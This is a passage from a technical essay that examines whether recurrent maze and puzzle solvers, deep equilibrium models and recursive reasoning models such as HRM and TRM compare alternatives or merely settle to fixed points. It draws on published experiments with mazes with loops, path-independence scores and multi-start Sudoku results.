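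The pictures suggested that the network marks dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive. Both kinds of mark then spread along the corridors. A junction stays unmarked until marks have arrived from all but one of its branches. It then becomes positive if any of those marks is positive, and negative otherwise. In a maze without loops this process cannot get stuck, because some junction always has at most one branch still undecided. The researcher later learned that this method is called dead-end filling.

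This version fills dead ends like the one in the eight-cell example, but it also spreads a positive mark from the start and goal. The researcher had been looking for learned optimisers, meaning trained networks that search for good solutions, and concluded that this was "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. But the researcher did not think it useful for studying more capable optimisers, because it could pursue only a narrow range of goals. The work led to FAR AI's research on the Sokoban agent.

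This evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of one researcher's reading of one maze, but a different network seems to work in a similar way. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes a recurrent maze solver that outputs the next move (up, down, left or right) instead of a picture of the route. Plots of where its state changes suggest that it starts from the dead ends and works inwards along many corridors at once. Its choice of move becomes correct only after the state around the player has stopped changing. This example matters because a similar process appears to determine an action, and someone might doubt that a network that only draws a route can be a planner at all.

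### Why mazes with one route cannot reveal a comparison

Testing such a network on larger mazes reveals little about whether it compares options. If a maze has only one complete route, every correct solver must return it, whether or not it compares routes.

The training data have the same limitation. A network that always took the shortest route and one that only removed dead ends would receive the same loss on every training maze, so training does not directly reward learning to compare route lengths. The FAR AI researcher suggests that progressive loss also favours whichever method needs the fewest iterations.

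These solvers should give different answers on mazes with loops, where some pairs of cells have at least two routes between them. A solver that compares lengths should return the shorter route. A dead-end filler should leave the whole loop in its answer, because every cell on a loop has two open neighbours and so never becomes a dead end. This includes loops that branch off the route and lead nowhere useful.

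### DT-Net on mazes with loops

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran this experiment on Bansal and colleagues' best maze network, which they call DT-Net. They first confirmed that it handles larger mazes, giving it 100 mazes at each size from 9x9 to 99x99 in steps of ten. With 3,000 iterations it solved all of them, although it had been trained on mazes no larger than 9x9 with at most 30 iterations.

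They then added loops by opening each remaining wall between cells with a fixed probability p. DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as p rose, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. In its wrong answers, DT-Net tended to leave the loops in the picture, as an algorithm that fills dead ends would.

A 9x9 maze has 40 places where two neighbouring cells could connect. A loop-free maze uses 24 of them, which leaves 16 walls, and opening any one creates a loop. If each wall is opened with probability p, the probability that all 16 stay closed is (1 - p)¹⁶, or about 19% at p = 0.1. A perfect dead-end filler would solve only the mazes that stay loop-free, so its success rate should drop rapidly even at small values of p.

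Knutson and colleagues measured the resemblance by writing a dead-end filler and comparing its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of p. The outputs were identical 98.8% of the time. Any two correct solvers agree on mazes without loops, so the matches there add nothing to the finding that DT-Net is accurate. The figure is impressive because of the mazes with loops, where DT-Net could match the filler only by making the same mistake in exactly the same squares. A network that picked the shorter route would have disagreed with the filler on those mazes.

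This is good evidence that DT-Net does not compare routes. If its activations encoded a score for each route and those scores determined the answer, one route should have disappeared.

Loops also change the result of a standard test for planning, which checks whether extra iterations improve the answer. DT-Net improves with extra iterations on single-route mazes, as a planner should, but on mazes with loops it stops improving by 30 iterations, with both routes still in its answer. The test is arguably better when the problems contain real alternatives, which is a reason to change the problems researchers use for it.

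Matching an algorithm's outputs is weaker evidence that a network runs it than matching its intermediate steps, because two programs can produce the same picture in different ways. For instance, one program might fill in the maze from its dead ends, while another grows paths outwards from the start and deletes those that fail to reach the goal. Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, but mean only that the outputs agree. They cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild and others, 2023) as providing some evidence that the intermediate states match too. Together with FAR AI's plots, this makes it more likely that DT-Net fills dead ends during its run as well as producing the same final picture as the algorithm.

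Even a network that matches an algorithm's steps on familiar mazes may not have learned a rule that carries over to others. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* describes recurrent networks that learned to imitate the steps of classical search strategies in mazes. They reproduced those steps at test time, but their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections.

### Where DT-Net departs from dead-end filling

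In all the training mazes, the start had exactly one open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues removed this restriction, so that the start could lie in the middle of a corridor or at a junction, and kept the mazes free of loops. Dead-end filling would still solve these mazes, because it never closes the start and would close each blind branch leading away from the start. But DT-Net's accuracy on 9x9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72.

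The failure rate stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew, but accuracy was lower when the start cell had more neighbours. The errors were often in or right beside the start cell, though sometimes large parts of the route were missing. Running more iterations did not fix these errors.

So DT-Net has not learned dead-end filling as a programmer would write it. Perhaps it learned something like the correct rule for ordinary corridors but treats the start as a special case, in a way that works only when one corridor leaves it. Training would never have penalised this shortcut. The explanation fits the errors near the start but fits the larger gaps less well, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures.

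DT-Net's failures when the start is at a junction weaken the claim that it runs a known algorithm more than the claim that it makes no comparison. A solver that compared distances would also handle these starts, so the failures are evidence against that description too, and give no particular reason to think that the network scores alternatives.

Knutson and colleagues found that most runs of DT-Net ended by alternating between two internal states. Bansal and colleagues had earlier concluded that their networks seemed to converge to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues examined the states between iterations 3,001 and 3,400, using 100 mazes of each size. The network alternated between two states in 79 of the 9x9 mazes and all 100 of the 39x39 mazes. It settled at a single point in only 15 of the 9x9 runs, and in none at sizes from 19x19 to 59x59. In a few runs the state jumped between two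 loops.

DT-Net usually settles into a repeating cycle and only occasionally on a fixed point. The cycling did not affect accuracy, because the network's final layers turned the different states into the same picture. But a stopping rule that waited for the residual to fall close to zero would never stop a network that alternates between two distant states. PI-Net, a related network that Anil and colleagues trained for path independence, reached a fixed point in every maze tested, but its answers matched dead-end filling far less often than DT-Net's, mostly because pieces of the route or loop were missing.

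### Retraining with loops

DT-Net may fail to choose between routes only because its training never required it to. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of it on 9x9 mazes with various values of p, alongside IT-Net, a simpler network they designed to settle on a fixed point. They measured accuracy on 1,000 mazes for each combination of maze size and p.

Overall accuracy jumped when p rose from 0 to 0.01, especially for DT-Net, even though this value of p puts a loop in only about 15% of the 9x9 training mazes, which have 16 walls to open. Some improvement was bound to happen, since most of the test mazes had loops and the training data now resembled them more closely. But the jump was so large that Knutson and colleagues suggested DT-Net had switched to a different class of algorithm, one that can deal with loops.

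They could not identify it. The retrained networks gave less consistent answers, and their accuracy on larger mazes fell as the mazes differed more from the training conditions. The copy of DT-Net trained without loops remained the best at solving very large loop-free mazes. With these networks and this training method, learning to handle alternatives thus reduced the ability to handle larger problems.

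The retrained networks' better results on mazes with loops do not show that they compare routes. A network might learn to break a loop at some arbitrary point, or to favour straight corridors, and still return the shortest route fairly often in a grid of 25 cells. In one of Knutson and colleagues' examples, IT-Net returned a single valid route of length 11 through a maze whose shortest route had length 8, which it would not have done if it reliably compared lengths. IT-Net also did better than the other networks on mazes with loops when none of them had seen a loop in training, so returning a single route does not depend on training with loops.

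The same design can also be applied to problems with more than one answer. *MazeNet* (2024) adapts Bansal and colleagues' architecture and training method to mazes with randomly removed walls, where the network must join several points by the shortest possible set of connections. These mazes offer many ways to join the points, and removing dead ends will not find the shortest. A network that solves them reliably must let the lengths of the alternatives affect its answer, so its internal computations would be a better place than DT-Net's to look for a comparison between alternatives.

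## Deep equilibrium models with a single resting state

DT-Net usually ends a run by alternating between two states, and nothing in its training requires it to settle. A deep equilibrium model is meant to settle, because its output is by definition a fixed point. Some of these models also reach the same resting state wherever they start, so one can work out in advance how they will respond to the tests for planning. Their response to one of the tests, intervention on the state, depends heavily on timing.

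### Solving for the fixed point

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, introduced the design for language modelling. They had noticed that when a deep network uses the same layer over and over, each further layer tends to change the state less, until the state is close to a fixed point. They therefore dropped the stack of layers and defined the state as the solution of

z* = f(z*, x)

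Here x is the input text, f is a network block such as a transformer layer, and z* is a list of numbers for each position in the text. A final layer uses z* to predict the next word.

The obvious way to find z* is plain iteration, which starts from zeros, applies f, and feeds the result back in. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that K iterations of an L-layer block amount to a weight-tied network K × L layers deep.

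But plain iteration is only one way to solve the equation. If g(z, x) = f(z, x) - z, a fixed point is a state where g equals zero, so any method for finding the zeros of a function will do. Newton's method uses the slope of g to estimate where the zero lies:

z(t+1) = z(t) - αB g(z(t), x)

Here α is a step size, and B is the inverse of the Jacobian of g. Computing that inverse for a large network takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which starts with a rough estimate of B and corrects it using the change in g from step to step. Another common choice, Anderson acceleration, combines several recent states and their residuals into the next guess.

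The halving rule, for which g is (1 - z)/2, shows the difference. Bai and colleagues start with B = -I, the negative of the identity matrix. With α = 1, the first step is then the same as in plain iteration, from 0 to 0.5. Over that step g falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a slope of -1/2, so B becomes -2 and the second step reaches 1 exactly. Plain iteration needs ten steps to come within 0.001 of 1. Real networks are nonlinear and take more steps, but the number still depends on the solver as well as on the problem.

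Broyden's method computes g at two states and uses the difference to calculate a third. This doesn't meet the definition of a comparison of options, because the method adopts neither of the first two states.

### Training through the fixed point

Ordinary training works backwards through every layer, so it has to store each layer's output. Bai and colleagues avoid this with implicit differentiation, which calculates how the resting state would move if a parameter changed, without going back through the steps that led to it.

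A parameter θ affects z* directly, by changing f, and also indirectly, because z* is itself an input to f. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*, x) gives

dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of f at the fixed point and ∂f/∂θ is the direct effect with z held at z*. Solving for dz*/dθ and multiplying by the effect of z* on the loss ℓ gives the gradient that training needs:

dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂z* · (I - J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

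Bai and colleagues write the same formula with the Jacobian of g, which is J - I, and a minus sign in front. For a contraction, the inverse of I - J equals I + J + J² + ..., so the formula adds up the direct effect, the effect of that change after one more iteration, and so on. For example, replacing the 1 in the halving rule with θ gives f = (z + θ)/2. The direct effect and J are both 1/2, so the inverse is 2 and the total effect is 1, which is correct because the rule comes to rest at θ. In a real network the matrix is too big to invert, so the solver finds the required product by solving a system of linear equations.

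Deep equilibrium models use much less memory in training than ordinary networks, but they are slower. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of more than 100 million words, a deep equilibrium transformer predicted text about as well as an ordinary 16-layer transformer of similar size, and used 2.7 GB of memory in training instead of 8.5 GB. It took about 2.8 times as long to train and 1.8 times as long to run as an 18-layer transformer.

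The formula depends on z* and on f at z*, but not on the states leading up to z*. Training therefore rewards the model only for where it comes to rest. It does not encourage good partial answers, and it neither encourages nor discourages comparing alternatives inside f.

Bai and colleagues also found that the solver needed more and more steps as training went on, possibly because training increased J and so made the fixed point harder to find. A model can therefore come to need more computation for the same problems.

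### The path independence hypothesis

A trained equilibrium model may have several fixed points for the same input, and the one it reaches may depend on its starting state. Anil and colleagues proposed the path independence hypothesis, which states that models that fit the training data in a path-independent way can use extra iterations at test time to gain accuracy on harder problems, while path-dependent models are worse at this.

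They measure path independence with the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two problems, A and B, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on each problem from the usual starting state, generally zeros, and record both final states.
2. Run it on A again, starting from B's final state, and on B again, starting from A's.
3. For each problem, compute the cosine similarity between its two final states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
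4. Average the results.

Bansal and colleagues ran a very similar test by swapping in the state from a different maze, but they checked whether the answer was right, whereas this score measures whether the state is the same.

Starting states borrowed from other problems might be unusually easy to recover from, so Anil and colleagues also ran an optimiser that searched for the starting state most likely to make the model fail. The table gives their results on 13x13 mazes and 64-bit prefix sums, for models trained on 9x9 mazes and 32-bit strings respectively. In the prefix-sum task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports, at every position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

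| Task and model | Score | Accuracy | Score after attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path-dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The contrast is striking but somewhat unfair. The path-dependent maze network trained with 8 iterations and ran for at most 12 in the test, while the path-independent one trained with 32 and could run for 500. Anil and colleagues tried up to 60 iterations for the path-dependent network and chose 12 because it did best there. But the attack can use an arbitrarily extreme starting state, and 12 iterations may be too few for its effect to fade. Even the halving rule, which is perfectly path-independent, would still be 244 away from its limit after 12 iterations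 if it began a million away. After 500, it would show no trace of the start. Some of the collapse to 0% may therefore come from the short run.

Better evidence comes from Anil and colleagues' comparison of many networks, which varied the training depth, the solver, the way of computing gradients and other settings. They ran every network for many iterations at test time. Networks with higher scores were much more accurate on both tasks, and the pattern also held for classifying blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying features of a graph. Path-dependent networks often got worse when they ran for longer than in training, even on problems of the same size as those in training.

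On the prefix-sum task, a model trained on 32-bit strings solves 64-bit ones when it runs for longer. It therefore passes two tests for planning, which check whether a model benefits from extra computation and whether it can solve larger problems. But the task has no routes or actions to compare, and a model can solve it by tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

### Changing path independence during training

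A correlation across networks could have some other cause, such as a training setting that improves the score and the accuracy separately. Anil and colleagues therefore took 12 prefix-sum configurations and retrained them in ways meant to raise or lower path independence:

- **Mixed starting states.** Half of the training examples started from zeros and half from random noise.
- **Random depth.** The number of iterations varied from one training pass to the next, between 3 and 63 for half of the networks and between 32 and 64 for the rest.
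- **Alignment penalty.** The network ran on each example from three random starting states and incurred a penalty when the final states were aligned.

Mixed starting states and random depth raised both the score and accuracy, on familiar and unfamiliar lengths alike. The penalty lowered both the score and accuracy, and the relationship between the two stayed on the same trend line.

This supports a causal link, though each change does more than alter path independence. Random depth also trains the network to run for different lengths of time, which alone might help it use extra iterations. The penalty gives more convincing evidence because it targets the agreement between final states without changing the run length. However, Anil and colleagues made these changes only on prefix sums, where the right answer is unique.

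Some of the networks with mixed starts were trained with only 6 iterations. After 6 iterations, some of these did badly even on familiar problems and were far from settling. With many more iterations at test time, they reached perfect accuracy on 32-bit strings and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-bit strings. Training had produced an update that led to the right resting state, although the networks had never reached that state before.

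### Correct answers without a fixed point

Bansal and colleagues attributed the success of their maze networks to convergence to a fixed point, and many later accounts do the same. Path independence is a weaker requirement, because the network may settle into the same repeating cycle from every starting state.

Anil and colleagues tested one highly path-independent maze network with plain iteration and with Broyden's method. The two solvers ended in different cycles, but accuracy was 99.98% with one and 99.97% with the other. The cycles were small, with successive states differing by 0.9%, 0.49% and 1.5% of the state's size in 9x9, 13x13 and 25x25 mazes, respectively.

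These cycles show no sign that the network is alternating between two candidate answers. They are small, the decoded answer is correct, and the mazes have only one route. On prefix sums, low scores for individual problems almost always came from runs that diverged, and most of those runs gave wrong answers.

Convergence to a fixed point doesn't guarantee a correct solution. In tests by Knutson and colleagues, PI-Net always converged to a fixed point, but it made mistakes on mazes larger than 59x59, and its accuracy was the same after 3,000 iterations as after 1,000. When the start could have more than one open neighbour, its accuracy on 9x9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.94, regardless of the number of iterations.

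Extra iterations bring a network closer to its resting state, which improves the answer only if the resting state is right. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) reports that low residuals went with low errors on mazes and difficult Sudokus, so training can make the two correlate. Part of that model's accuracy comes from trying several random starting states, which would not help a fully converged model with one resting state per problem.

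### Brief and sustained interventions

Suppose that an experimenter pushes the state of a contracting network by an amount d and then lets it run. After n more iterations, the gap between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one is at most

λⁿ ||d||

A path-independent network without this guarantee may take longer to recover and follow a less direct route, but it must eventually return to the same long-run behaviour. Briefly changing part of the network's state early on can therefore leave the final answer unchanged, even if the network always relies on that part. A negative result from such an experiment gives little evidence about whether the network uses its plan.

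A push repeated at every step changes where the state comes to rest. If the experimenter adds 0.1 after every application of the halving rule, the state settles at 1.2 instead of 1. In effect, the experimenter has replaced the rule with one that has a different fixed point, and the state returns to 1 when the pushing stops. Bush and colleagues added their vectors to the Sokoban agent's activations at every step, so their experiment could have worked on a path-independent network. In such a network, the experiment would measure how the solver responds to an altered problem, which is slightly different from whether it carries out a plan supplied by the experimenter.

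Pushing the state late in the computation also avoids the problem, because too few iterations remain for the network to undo the push. But a push just before the final layers read the state may show only that those layers read it, not how the earlier iterations used the plan.

Brief interventions can even suggest the opposite of the truth. The dead-end filler in the eight-cell maze never reopens a cell, so when the link f-b is open, a single mark on x permanently switches it to the longer route, even though it doesn't compare options. The solver in which every cell stores its distance to G does compare options. If an experimenter overwrites the distance at x with 10, this solver briefly ranks c above x. One iteration later, x resets to 2 because b is still 1 step from G, and the solver returns to the short route. An experimenter who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the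 filler follows its plan and that the distance solver does not.

### The starting guess and the final answer

If a path-independent network runs for long enough, it reaches the same answer whether its first guess at a plan is good or bad, although a good guess may save time.

This helps interpret the wall-removal experiments on the Sokoban agent. When Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route during an episode, the agent kept to its longer route in two cases out of five. A path-independent network with enough time would settle in the same state as if the wall had never been there. The two cases therefore have three possible explanations: the agent depends on its history, it had too little time to change its plan, or it would have chosen the longer route on the new board anyway. Comparing the agent with a fresh copy on the same board and in the same position, with plenty of thinking steps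 for both, would help distinguish these explanations.

Path independence is also evidence against a solver that compares routes over time, keeping one route's length in memory until it has measured another. If an experimenter overwrites the stored length with 1, no real route can be shorter, so the false record stays unless the solver measures the routes again. A network that recovers from every starting state cannot be relying on a permanent record of this sort.

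### A comparison inside the update

Other kinds of comparison are fully compatible with a single resting state. Suppose that a system receives scores u and v for two routes and applies

z(t+1) = (z(t) + max(u, v))/2

This is the halving rule with the larger score in place of 1. It is a path-independent contraction with λ = 1/2, and it converges to max(u, v). If u is 0.8 and v is 0.3, it converges to 0.8, and the system takes the route with that score. Swapping the two scores switches the route, so the system compares options in the sense defined earlier, and it does so at every iteration.

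The example is artificial, but deep equilibrium models can contain such an operation. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) argues for using the method in networks that learn to imitate algorithms, partly because it places no restriction on the choice of f. The update can therefore include a max aggregator, which combines the messages reaching a node in a graph by keeping the largest values. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, takes a maximum over actions, and its update is a contraction when it discounts future rewards.

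Attention, the central operation in Bai and colleagues' transformers, also scores several positions in the text and weights them by their relative scores. This amounts to comparing options only if the positions stand for things the system could adopt, and in a language model they are usually earlier words.

The number of resting states, the speed of convergence and the Asymptotic Alignment score do not answer the main question. For PI-Net, the evidence comes from its answers on mazes with loops.

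### When training removes the need for iterations

A network can also learn to start so close to its resting state that extra computation no longer helps. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) found this in a newer type of equilibrium model, the Attractor Model. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, produces a first guess at the output. A smaller module refines the guess by solving for a fixed point, and receives the original guess again at every iteration. The solver stops when the residual, relative to the size of the state, falls below a tolerance, or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations, so the model needs no separately trained stopping mechanism.

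Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained Attractor Models with 140 million, 370 million and 770 million parameters and compared them with Parcae, a language model that repeats a block of layers without solving for a fixed point. They varied the number of iterations at test time. Parcae improved steadily up to about eight iterations. The Attractor Models performed best after one iteration and came close to that with none, using only the backbone's guess. The smallest Attractor Model did at least as well with no iterations as the Parcae model of the same size did with eight.

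They call this equilibrium internalization. The guess and the resting state are in the same format, so the final layer can decode either one, and training on the resting state also moves the guess closer to it. The way the layers are divided probably also helps. In the largest model, the backbone has 35 of the 37 layers, so it has ample capacity to do the computation itself.

The starting guess made a large difference in a smaller model with 60 million parameters. The solver converged for 99.7% of the text when it started from the backbone's guess, compared with 71.3% when it started from zeros, and the model's predictions were considerably better. This is consistent with path independence because the solver has a limited number of iterations, so a good start matters even if every start leads to the same fixed point. The choice of start also affects what the model learns. When the module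 received the guess only at the start, rather than at every iteration, the solver converged for just 12.4% of the text.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also argue that equilibrium training keeps a model stable, because the factor (I - J)⁻¹ in the gradient grows without limit as the model approaches a state where I - J has no inverse. The argument is weaker for their two smaller language models, which save compute by using I in place of the inverse, so their gradient contains nothing that could grow without limit. In the halving example, this shortcut gives an effect of 1/2 instead of 1, the right direction but half the size. In practice the shortcut worked well, and in the 60-million-parameter model the full gradient was only slightly better.

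The evidence for internalization comes from language modelling. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also trained a 27-million-parameter model that solved 93.1% of a set of hard mazes, but it had no backbone to supply the first guess, so its results do not show whether internalization also happens in maze solvers.

A network may fail the test of extra computation because of internalization. If the refining module compared options during training, the backbone could learn to produce the chosen option directly, much as Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero variant learned from search and then acted without it. Something similar might explain why Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent benefited less from thinking time late in training while its success rate kept rising, although they suggest that the agent had learned when to pause. Testing copies of a network saved earlier in training would show whether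 extra iterations once helped it, and whether its first guess improved as that benefit faded.

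## Recursive reasoning models with several resting states

A path-independent network reaches the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. Many trained networks lack this property. On a single problem they have several resting states, some of which decode to wrong answers, and the starting state helps determine where the network ends up.

The dead-end filler already behaves like this in the eight-cell maze with the link f-b open. Closing x or c at the start determines which route remains.

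A small change to the halving rule has a similar effect:

z(t+1) = (z(t) + 1)/2 if z(t) is positive

z(t+1) = (z(t) - 1)/2 if z(t) is negative

Starting from 0.1, the rule produces 0.55, 0.775 and so on, approaching 1. Starting from -0.1, it produces -0.55, -0.775 and so on, approaching -1. Both 1 and -1 are attractors, and each has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. If the right answer is 1, a run from -0.1 gets further from it with every iteration, while the residual shrinks exactly as it does in the run from 0.1.

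### How the two models compute an answer

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learns a type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. HRM attracted attention by solving hard Sudokus and 30x30 mazes on which much larger language models of the time scored zero. The paper describes it as excelling at tasks that need "extensive search and backtracking", which would make it a natural candidate for a planner.

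HRM has a low-level state zL, which changes often, and a high-level state zH, which changes rarely. In the notation of Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the updates are

zL ← f(L)(zH + zL + x), at every step

zH ← f(H)(zH + zL), at the end of each cycle

By default a cycle has two low-level steps, a segment has two cycles, and a run has up to 16 segments. A final layer decodes the answer from zH alone, and zH carries over to the next segment. A second readout gives one value for halting and one for continuing, and HRM stops when the value of halting is higher. This comparison is between stopping and continuing, not between two solutions to the puzzle.

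The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, proposed as a simplification, uses one two-layer network for both jobs. Its states are an answer y and a latent state z. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, set out the order of the updates:

1. The network updates z several times, using the puzzle x, the current y and the current z.
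2. It then updates y once, using only y and z.
3. After several such cycles, a final layer decodes the answer from y.

On Sudoku, TRM updates z six times for each update of y and runs three of these cycles per segment, so each segment uses the network 21 times. TRM also replaces the two halting values with a single estimate of whether the current answer is right. With about a fifth of HRM's parameters, it reached 87.4% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

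HRM's designers meant the slow state for abstract planning, but the evidence for that division of labour is weak. Glass and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with only the low-level module did about as well as HRM. TRM did lose 15.5 percentage points when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged its two states into one. But Glass and colleagues built a version with a single state, half of which changes slowly, and decoded the answer from the slow half only. This version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme. A slow readout seems to help whether or not there is a separate planning module.

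Both models use weight tying and input injection, and both are trained with a loss on their answer after every segment. HRM's training also replaces the inverse of I - J with I, the same shortcut that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad used in their smaller language models. The justification for this shortcut assumes that the state has stopped changing, and in particular that a state with the right answer is a fixed point.

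### Ren and Liu's case that HRM guesses

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this assumption. It held up well on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, where later segments did not change the solution once HRM had found it. On much easier puzzles, with one row or even one cell blank, HRM's answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In some cases HRM never filled in the one missing digit correctly. A program that searched and backtracked would easily solve such a puzzle, so these failures suggest that HRM did not learn a general search procedure.

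Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and no nearly finished grids. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

They also tracked the error from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. The average over many puzzles falls smoothly because the puzzles reach their solutions at different times. Bush and colleagues averaged the Sokoban probe score over 1,000 episodes, so a gradual rise in that average doesn't show that any single plan improved gradually.

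Ren and Liu tracked the model's state by projecting it onto the two directions in which it varied most. In some runs the state reached the solution within a few segments. In others it stayed in one area for a while, then jumped away and reached the solution almost at once. In some failed runs it wandered or oscillated, and in others it settled on a spurious fixed point, which decodes to a wrong grid.

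For one puzzle on which HRM lingers, the state was started from many points on the plane. It reached the correct resting state in one or two segments when it started nearer to that state, but when it started nearer to the wrong one, it stayed there for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently. A clear boundary separated the two regions. A state that has entered an attractor's basin cannot leave, because the update is deterministic and the puzzle never changes. Where HRM lingers and then escapes, it must have been passing through a region of slow change that only resembles an attractor.

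Wrong grids may attract the state because they are nearly right. Ren and Liu defined a conflict count

E = sum of max(0, n(d, u) - 1) over all digits d and units u

Here a unit is a row, column or box, and n(d, u) is the number of times digit d appears in unit u. A row with three 5s adds 2 to E. The wrong resting state sat in a shallow dip of E. On the straight line from there to the correct state, E rose slightly before falling to zero. The researchers say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises E. E also ignores the clues, so a legal grid that contradicts them would score zero.

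Ren and Liu conclude that HRM adopts the first fixed point it finds, usually the one nearest its starting state, and that this is more like guessing than reasoning. If so, more guesses should improve accuracy. They obtained extra guesses by swapping digits, since a Sudoku with its 3s and 7s exchanged is the same puzzle but a new input to HRM. They also ran ten copies of the network saved at different points in training, then took a majority vote among the runs that had halted. The table gives the accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme in percent.

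| Runs | Original training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

On Maze-Hard, a set of 30x30 mazes, using saved copies and swapping the start and goal raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from the saved copies. Spurious fixed points were rarer on Maze-Hard, and most failures came from answers that kept changing.

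"Guessing" describes only how HRM ends up in one of a few plausible resting states. Most of its work goes into producing those states. A Sudoku with 50 blanks has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings, so picking at random could not solve 55% of such puzzles. The gains from voting are also weaker evidence of guessing than Ren and Liu suggest. They argue that the number of attempts should matter less to a deliberate reasoner, but careful reasoners make mistakes too, and voting reduces independent mistakes whatever their cause. The long plateaus and the dependence on the starting state are better evidence.

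### Four landscapes

Huang, Geng and Kolter, in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, treat wrong attractors as something that training can reduce. They ran networks from 512 random starting states across 256 Sudokus and distinguished four cases:

1. Every attractor within reach decodes to a wrong answer. Neither longer runs nor more starts will help.
2. Right and wrong attractors coexist. More starts improve the chance of landing in the right basin, and longer runs help only a run that is already in it.
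3. There is a right attractor, but its basin is narrow or pulls weakly. More starts help to find it and longer runs help to settle there, within limits.
4. The right attractor has a broad, stable basin. Longer runs reliably improve the answer.

To move networks towards the fourth case, they changed the training of a TRM-style network in two ways. Each run began from a random state instead of a fixed one, and each update included a little noise:

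z(k+1) = z(k) + (1 - λ)(f(z(k), x) - z(k)) + βε

Here ε is random noise. With the best values found, λ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the state moves 95% of the way to where f would take it, plus a small random push. Training from random starts covers more of the state space and penalises a network for giving different answers to the same puzzle, which encourages path independence.

The table gives the accuracy in percent. An outer iteration is one segment.

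| Network | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary deep network | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| TRM-style network, 16 outer iterations | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| Random starts in training | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| Random starts and noise in training | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| The same, 64 outer iterations | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| The same, 64 outer iterations and 128 starts | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The contrast between 99.8% and 2.6% overstates the benefit of recurrence, since the higher figure comes from 128 long runs. In a fairer comparison, with the same amount of computation for each network, an ordinary network with 42 different blocks of layers solved 2.6% of the test Sudokus, and a network that applied two blocks 21 times solved 32.6%. The ordinary network solved 93.8% of its training puzzles, so it had largely memorised them.

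The maze results also need care, because Maze-Hard contains mazes with several equally short routes but the scoring accepts only one. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, found that many of TRM's supposed failures on Maze-Hard were valid alternative paths. Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique so that each maze has only one shortest route. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes a chance to see how a network chooses between equally short routes. The mazes may still contain longer routes. If they do, they are harder than the loop-free mazes on which DT-Net learned, because removing dead ends would not be enough to find the shortest route.

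*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.9% on Maze-Unique, up from 93.0%, with a network that repeatedly revises its previous answer. The paper also lists TRM at 77.9% on the same benchmark, while Huang and colleagues' table lists it at 44.9%, so small differences between methods on this benchmark mean little.

### Depth, breadth and selection

Huang and colleagues call the length of a run "depth" and the number of starting states "breadth". Increasing either uses more computation, but they differ in whether any step compares options.

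With 128 starts, the system has up to 128 finished answers and has to return one. Huang and colleagues returned the answer from the run with the smallest average residual over its last three iterations. This meets the definition of a comparison of options because each answer is an option, its residual is the evaluation, and swapping the best run's residual with another's would change the answer returned. A majority vote also meets the definition, with the number of votes as the evaluation. But the comparison happens outside the recurrence, in a few lines of ordinary code, and no run receives information about the others.

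Running one trajectory for longer involves no selection step. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) points out that HRM and TRM are deterministic and produce a single trajectory, which limits their ability to explore alternatives. The gain from 86.4% to 93.0% on Sudoku came from depth alone, and a network could achieve it by settling. The test of extra computation should therefore use only one start, because with several, an improvement may show only that the selection rule works.

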